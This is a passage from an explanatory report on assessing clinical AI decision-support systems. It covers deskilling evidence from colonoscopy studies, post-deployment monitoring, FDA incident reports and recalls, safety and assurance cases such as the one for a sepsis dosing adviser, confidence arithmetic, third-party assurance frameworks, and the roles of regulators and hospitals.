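Assessors should compare the old and new models case by case, as well as by total score. Suppose the old model gets 80 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 85. The new model may have corrected 11 mistakes and made 6 new ones. A difference of 11 to 6 could easily be due to chance. Clinicians should also read the six new mistakes before anyone approves the change, because one serious error, such as a missed case of meningitis, could outweigh the gain in total score.

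### Whether users lose skill

Adenomas are bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors look for them with a camera in a procedure called colonoscopy, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done with the AI off at four Polish centres.

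The centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

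Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors had become less motivated and focused when working without AI, but they acknowledge other explanations. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more hurried, but the researchers had no data on inspection times. The largest falls were at the centres with the highest initial detection rates, which could partly reflect unusually good results beforehand.

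With AI, doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, more than without it in the same months but still below the original 28.4 per cent. This fits both accounts, since either the AI only partly made up for a loss of skill or there were fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

A Norwegian follow-up found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

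| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had AI, but after adjustment there was no sign that the improvement lasted. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they had removed the AI completely, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. The study does not rule out a real loss, because by a rough calculation from its confidence interval, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen by 5 points, nearly as much as in Poland. It also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding small ones.

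In Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a centre with AI in half its rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, but the experience doctors gained over those years could have masked some loss of skill. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI. It suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The patients in the two groups may also have differed, since the study did not assign them at random. Either way, a hospital should track serious findings separately from total detections.

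There is even less evidence about trainees. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, found no trial that later tested trainees without AI. Even so, *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a US survey in which 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

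Some lost skills may not matter. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Better technology later made opening the abdomen unnecessary for many complications. The comparison is reassuring only if the AI is reliably available and people no longer need the skill to catch its mistakes. A hospital that still needs the skill could measure clinicians' performance before introducing the AI, and afterwards in scheduled sessions without it.

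### How common monitoring is

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71 per cent of the US hospitals surveyed used predictive AI in 2024. Of these, 79 per cent evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after introducing them, including 58 per cent that did so for most or all. Another 18 per cent did not know whether they had done so.

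*From Algorithm to Bedside*, by contrast, states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. Both could be true, because a hospital that checks one figure once a year can answer yes to a survey about monitoring. Only about half the hospitals replied to the survey, and those that monitor their models may have been more likely to reply. Three-quarters of the hospitals using predictive AI made several groups accountable for evaluating it, which brings in more expertise but can leave it unclear who has the authority to switch a system off.

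The withdrawal of AI systems from use is poorly documented. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (2026), a review of AI used in hospital operations, found direct evidence of permanent withdrawal in only one case.

### What incident reports can show

Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to monitor, but they are a poor measure of how often problems occur. Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports to the FDA about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98 per cent of the reports. Those devices aren't necessarily the most dangerous, since their makers may have more customers or report more diligently. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73 per cent did not indicate whether a health professional had made the report. Two reports were classified as deaths, and both deaths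 were apparently unrelated to the device.

The FDA's reporting form sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths. A model that has drifted may still run exactly as built, so staff may not consider its errors malfunctions. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that reports also record the software version, the input, the system's advice, the user's response and, where possible, how many patients the system was used on. The number of patients matters because ten wrong alerts in 1,000 patients call for a different response than ten in a million.

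Recalls are a stronger signal, but they come late. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices, typically 458 days after authorisation. The most common kind of problem recorded was with how people used the device, which affected 12 of the 43. Tests of the model alone would probably have missed many of these problems.

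### From the field back to the requirements

*Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, from the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), advises programmes to use test results to decide what data to collect and what to develop next. It also warns that the measures a team starts with will not be the right ones for the system.

The hypothetical hospital had required its software to withhold a score when a reading was more than four hours old and to ask an available staff member for a new one. Suppose the logs show that this works during the day, but that requests at night often wait 90 minutes because nobody is free. The software meets the requirement as written, yet patients go without a score when the fewest staff are on duty. The team could add a requirement that unanswered requests go to the nurse in charge after 30 minutes, and track how many patients have a new reading within an hour.

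Someone must be responsible for each finding of this kind and have a deadline for dealing with it, so that it does not linger as Patriot's misclassification problem did.

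## Who decides that the evidence is enough, and on what argument?

Before a hospital starts using a decision-support system, and again after a major update, someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. The evidence may include tests on stored cases, a staged shift, a silent trial and a list of known faults, all from different teams. An assurance case sets out how this evidence is meant to support the decision, so that others can check the reasoning as well as the results.

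### Claims, evidence and doubts

An assurance case starts with a top claim about a system in a stated use and divides it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support directly with evidence. If the top claim is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the method to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s described arguments that make a conclusion probable without proving it. His scheme includes the reasons for thinking that the evidence supports the claim and the circumstances in which the claim would be false.

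Hawkins distinguishes two ways to challenge a claim. Suppose a hospital claims that its alert never uses old readings, and cites a month of logs. A record of the alert using an old reading last Tuesday would rebut the claim. Discovering that the logs covered only day shifts would undercut the argument, because the logs would not be enough to establish the claim, even though it might still be true.

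The AI Clinician is an experimental system for intensive care that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, produced some of the evidence that an assurance case for it would need, though they did not write a full case. With clinical experts, they defined four dangerous decisions, such as leaving very low blood pressure almost untreated, or giving the maximum dose of vasopressor to someone whose blood pressure is already high. They then retrained the system with a penalty for each of these decisions.

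In hospital records covering 984,269 decision points, doctors made one of the dangerous decisions 21,489 times (2.2 per cent). The original adviser would have recommended one 20,079 times and the retrained version 18,929 times (1.9 per cent).

The top claim in a short case for the retrained version might be that intensive care doctors treating adults with sepsis make fewer dangerous dosing decisions with the adviser than without it. The table lists the sub-claims, all of which have to hold, and the evidence available in 2022.

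| Sub-claim | Evidence in 2022 | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The team has identified the important dosing errors | Four scenarios from experts and published research | Others are missing, such as giving extra fluid to patients with heart failure |
| 2. The adviser recommends these errors less often than doctors make them | 18,929 recommendations against 21,489 decisions | The count comes from the data used for training, and some of the doctors' decisions were probably deliberate and justified |
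| 3. Doctors reject enough of the dangerous advice and accept enough of the safe advice | None | Nobody had tested the adviser with doctors |
| 4. The adviser works with live data on a ward | None | Field tests were still to come |

### What the missing user study does to the case

Without sub-claim 3, the case fails even if the adviser is safer than the doctors. In 10,000 decisions at the rates above, doctors alone would make about 218 dangerous choices and the adviser would recommend about 192. Suppose that both are wrong in 96 of the same decisions. In another 96, only the adviser is wrong, and doctors follow it half the time, which adds 48 dangerous choices. In the remaining 122, only the doctors would have been wrong, and they accept the safer advice a third of the time, which prevents about 41. The total rises from about 218 to about 225.

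This gap is common in the field. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* points out that assurance arguments about the AI function do not fully cover how clinicians interact with it. Festor and colleagues themselves wanted bedside staff to appraise the adviser before it was widely used.

In a later user study, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, the same group (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a researcher playing the nurse and a screen of dosing advice. Each doctor saw six patients, two of them with unsafe advice. The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop the advice if a machine were about to carry it out. The doctors said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations (95 per cent confidence interval 75 to 91) and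 29 per cent of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92 per cent if it includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion.

The study supports sub-claim 3 only for glaring errors. The researchers invented the advice, chose extreme doses for the unsafe recommendations and put the doctors under no time pressure. They acknowledge that the extreme doses may have made doctors look better at stopping unsafe advice than they are.

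The earlier records suggest a more serious problem, because doctors had given no vasopressors and little or no fluid at 54 per cent of the decision points where blood pressure was very low. If the adviser recommends the same, it will often confirm what the doctor already intended, and nobody will stop it. A case that counts the doctor as a safeguard therefore needs evidence about errors that doctors also tend to make.

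Eye tracking of 19 of the doctors showed that they did not look at the on-screen explanations more when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. A supplier might also cite such explanations as a safeguard, but these data do not support that argument.

### The temptation to confirm

The Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, although it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called that case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The case missed the main dangers, and he concluded that a properly prepared one would have saved the aircraft.

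The safety engineer Nancy Leveson sees a weakness in the method itself. In Hawkins's summary of her objection, people who set out to show a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to ignore evidence that it is not. The problem gets worse if they write the case after the design is finished, when a serious fault would be expensive to fix, or treat the case as a document to file.

Hawkins replies that better practice can deal with this. In his method, the people writing the case look for challenges each time they divide a claim, before going further. Independent reviewers then examine the case, and its writers reconsider it whenever the system or its use changes. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter form of assurance case, also recommends recording doubts and their answers in the case itself, and describes a "countercase", an argument that the top claim is false.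 People told to argue that the sepsis adviser makes treatment more dangerous would probably have started with sub-claim 3.

The reply is sensible, but *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic process, the search for doubts can also suffer from confirmation bias and depend on how much the reviewers know. A team could list only minor doubts, answer them all and become more confident without good reason.

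There is also little evidence that assurance cases make systems safer, as Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on the method themselves, concede in *Safety Cases*. The main study of the method's effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. *Safety Cases* calls for research comparing safety cases with other uses of the same money, such as following detailed technical standards. A smaller experiment could test Hawkins's reply. Several teams would get the same evidence about a system, with one serious flaw hidden in it. Half would write only an ordinary case, half would add a countercase, and the researchers would count how many teams in each group found the flaw.

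### How confident the decision-maker can be

Doubts about separate claims add up quickly. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of a case that an advanced AI model would not help people carry out cyberattacks. It had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, a reader needed to be 99.3 per cent confident in each:

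0.993^7 ≈ 0.95

The sepsis case has only four sub-claims. If an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each and the sub-claims are independent, confidence in all four is 0.95^4, or 81 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of all four, the assessor would need to be nearly 99 per cent sure of each, and a simulation with 38 doctors and invented advice is far too weak to justify that much confidence in sub-claim 3.

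Separate lines of evidence can strengthen the case for a claim. If a simulation and a ward pilot each have a 10 per cent chance of misleading the assessor, and their faults are unrelated, the chance that both mislead is 1 per cent. But if the same enthusiastic doctors took part in both, the second study adds much less.

The probabilities are mostly judgements. Barrett and colleagues tried using language models as a panel of experts to estimate them, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily right. They found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, though the attempt could still improve a case. A ranking of the weakest claims would probably help a hospital most, because it shows where to focus the next month of testing.

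### A framework for outside assessors

An outside assessor has less reason than the developer to reach a favourable conclusion. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a process for such assessors. They describe an audit as a check on results, usually after release and often to find fault. Assurance, in contrast, also covers how people built the system, can begin when the system is only an idea, and aims to improve it.

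They set five requirements for the process:

- It covers both the way people developed the system and the results.
- It covers every stage, from the original idea to monitoring, and everyone involved, including users and people the system affects.
- It gives assessors clear instructions.
- It produces specific recommendations.
- There is evidence that it is usable and effective.

The framework has four components. A responsibility matrix shows who should have done what at each stage, and an interview protocol lists the questions for each person. The assessor also collects data, code and documents. A maturity matrix describes four levels of practice, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate ratings for process and outcome. For example, a team that never considered how people do the job today would be rated "lagging" on process. The assessor uses a report template to turn the ratings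 into an overall grade and recommendations.

One possible grade is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation". This is useful because a supplier that withholds its test data cannot pass by default.

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. One tagged business documents at a large company, and the company had already abandoned it. Interviews with four employees showed that managers had pushed for the project to demonstrate that the company was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. Its developers had not adequately consulted the intended users and built a tool nobody had asked for. The other system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. One of the seven people interviewed about it, a user, wanted to know how the model affected people later but had no way to find out.

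These findings are useful, especially the first, which an assessor could have made before anyone wrote any code. But they are weak evidence for the framework. The researchers ran both trials themselves and used the first trial to write the maturity matrix, so only the second was a test on new material. They interviewed nobody who needed housing, and they collected no data on model performance or other outcomes, so they did not test half of what the first requirement covers.

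After a 10-minute presentation, six experts in assurance, auditing or governance mostly thought the framework comprehensive and usable. Nobody has yet tested whether two assessors would give the same system the same grade, or whether organisations that follow the recommendations end up with better systems. Kim and colleagues say a true test of effectiveness would need a randomised study over several years. Independent tests are also desirable because the university centre that funded the research receives sponsorship from PwC, an accounting firm that could benefit from a market for AI assurance.

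### THEMIS 5.0 and the users' own priorities

The EU-funded project THEMIS 5.0 gives the people who use an AI system a larger role in assessing it. The project has worked with clinicians, port operators and journalists, and its tools are meant to help them judge when they can rely on a system's output. Ruston McAleer and Borotis, who work for two of the project's partners, describe these users' needs and concerns. Clinicians wanted high accuracy and a way to distinguish real medical differences between groups from bias in the model. Journalists were concerned that accuracy varied between languages. Port operators wanted models that stay stable when conditions change, and worried about preferential treatment of certain vessels or companies.

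The project's tools include accuracy assessments for individual outputs, a "Fairness Evaluator" that explains differences between groups in words, and Spyderisk, which models how risks arise from the combination of a model, its data and its surroundings. A "Persona Analyser" identifies what each user cares about most, such as fairness over robustness.

Asking users about their priorities can reveal requirements that a general list would miss. But a clinician's priorities shouldn't lower the standard for a patient, who bears the risk and may never see the screen. A hospital could let users choose which results to see first while keeping the same minimum standards for everyone.

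Ruston McAleer and Borotis report no results on whether people make better decisions with these tools. A trial could test this by giving some clinicians the tools and others only ordinary accuracy figures, then comparing how often each group follows wrong advice. In September 2026 the project published a policy brief, 21c Consultancy's *Building Trustworthy AI in Complex Socio-Technical Systems*, which recommends involving the people affected, defining trustworthiness for each setting, and continuing ethical and legal assessment.

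### What official bodies ask for

Regulators generally want to know whether a product reduces risk to an acceptable level, but Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, notes that they differ greatly in how they decide and what evidence they require. In Britain, new systems in defence, nuclear power and rail need a safety case before approval, according to Habli and colleagues. Other regimes rely on detailed standards. Barrett and colleagues cite ISO 26262 for car electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software, which can set how rigorous the safety work must be for a given level of risk. Standards make products easier to compare and leave less room for clever argument, but they work best where engineers already know how such systems fail.

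Regulators can approve a medical AI system without evidence about users' decisions or patients' outcomes. Almost none of the AI devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025 had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. The agency's change control plans cover later versions of a device and do not address that gap. Festor and colleagues noted in their simulation study that in Europe even systems that only advise can need rigorous testing and audits by notified bodies, the organisations that check products against EU rules. Kim and colleagues consider the EU's AI Act and the NIST framework still quite broad, though they cite research showing that assessors increasingly use both as common standards. An assessor who follows them still has to decide how many wrong recommendations a nurse may accept.

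The Department of Defense's 2025 testing guidebook is more explicit about users, and advises government testers to examine human-machine teaming and calibrated trust. It also notes that nobody can test many AI components comprehensively, because their outputs are hard to predict and small changes in input can alter them. It therefore advises test teams to join a project early, check that each requirement is testable in practice as well as in principle, and use mathematical proofs where they can.

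The guidebook is advisory and sets no general pass mark. It excludes systems whose only AI is hand-written rules, on the grounds that ordinary software testing is enough for them. Patriot's classifier, which used fixed criteria to identify missiles, would probably be excluded. But its crews still trusted it too much, so a programme should test how people use such systems even when the software needs no special test methods.

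Staff from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations have proposed a fuller process based on assurance cases. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the top claim for every system is that, within its defined scope, it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. For a decision-support system, the intended outcome is a better decision, so test results for the model alone could not support the claim.

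Their process combines safety, security, legal and performance evidence in one argument. In their example, a robot passes a mechanical safety review and a conventional security test, but an attacker could still make it move dangerously by feeding it misleading sensor data. Each team did its job, but neither checked whether an attack could make the robot unsafe.

Kapusta and colleagues define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence, but they call a system "assured" when the relevant people have that confidence and have accepted the case. A persuasive presentation could produce both without good grounds. The person who approves a system should therefore record which evidence justified the decision and which doubts remained.

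### Who should judge

The developer knows the system best and can fix faults while they are still cheap to fix. One of the experts whom Kim and colleagues interviewed, a lawyer at a car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, because internal teams know the system and the business better. But developers have reasons to judge their own system too favourably. Barrett and colleagues think developers inevitably have blind spots, and recommend outside "red-teamers" whose explicit task is to find flaws in the safety case.

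A buyer such as a hospital has a strong claim to decide whether the evidence is enough for its own wards. It knows its patients and staff, and it must deal with the consequences. The right threshold for Epic's sepsis score differed so much between hospitals that no central body could have chosen one for all of them. But many organisations lack the staff or money to design an assessment, and a small hospital has less power than a national health service to get test data from a supplier.

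Regulators can require that data and keep a product off the market. They also see many products, so they may notice a fault that looks like bad luck to a single hospital. But limited expertise constrains any official body. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that even the US Air Force, with 75 years of experience in testing, had no service-wide group of AI experts and relied largely on improvised methods for testing AI. The Air Force also had no standard way to measure how well people and systems work together. Habli and colleagues also note an imbalance in skills between the people who develop safety cases and those who assess them.

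Independent assessors can specialise, and they have less to lose from an unfavourable finding. However, they often depend on the developer for access and on a client for their fee, and no established system accredits them. *Assurance 2.0* adds that outside reviewers usually become involved late and only occasionally. Kim and colleagues found that, in both projects, people had already left or forgotten early decisions, so even in a well-run late review, assessors may be unable to find out why a team chose its target or data set.

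No single judge has the access, skill and independence to do the whole job, but several can divide it. For the hypothetical hospital's alert, the supplier could write the case for the model, and the hospital could add evidence about its own nurses. An outside assessor with access to both sets of data would then look for flaws in the argument. The regulator would set minimum standards and require the supplier to provide that access. The hospital's medical director would make the final decision. The director could overrule a serious objection that the assessor still held, but would have to explain why in writing and state which result would lead the hospital to switch the alert off.
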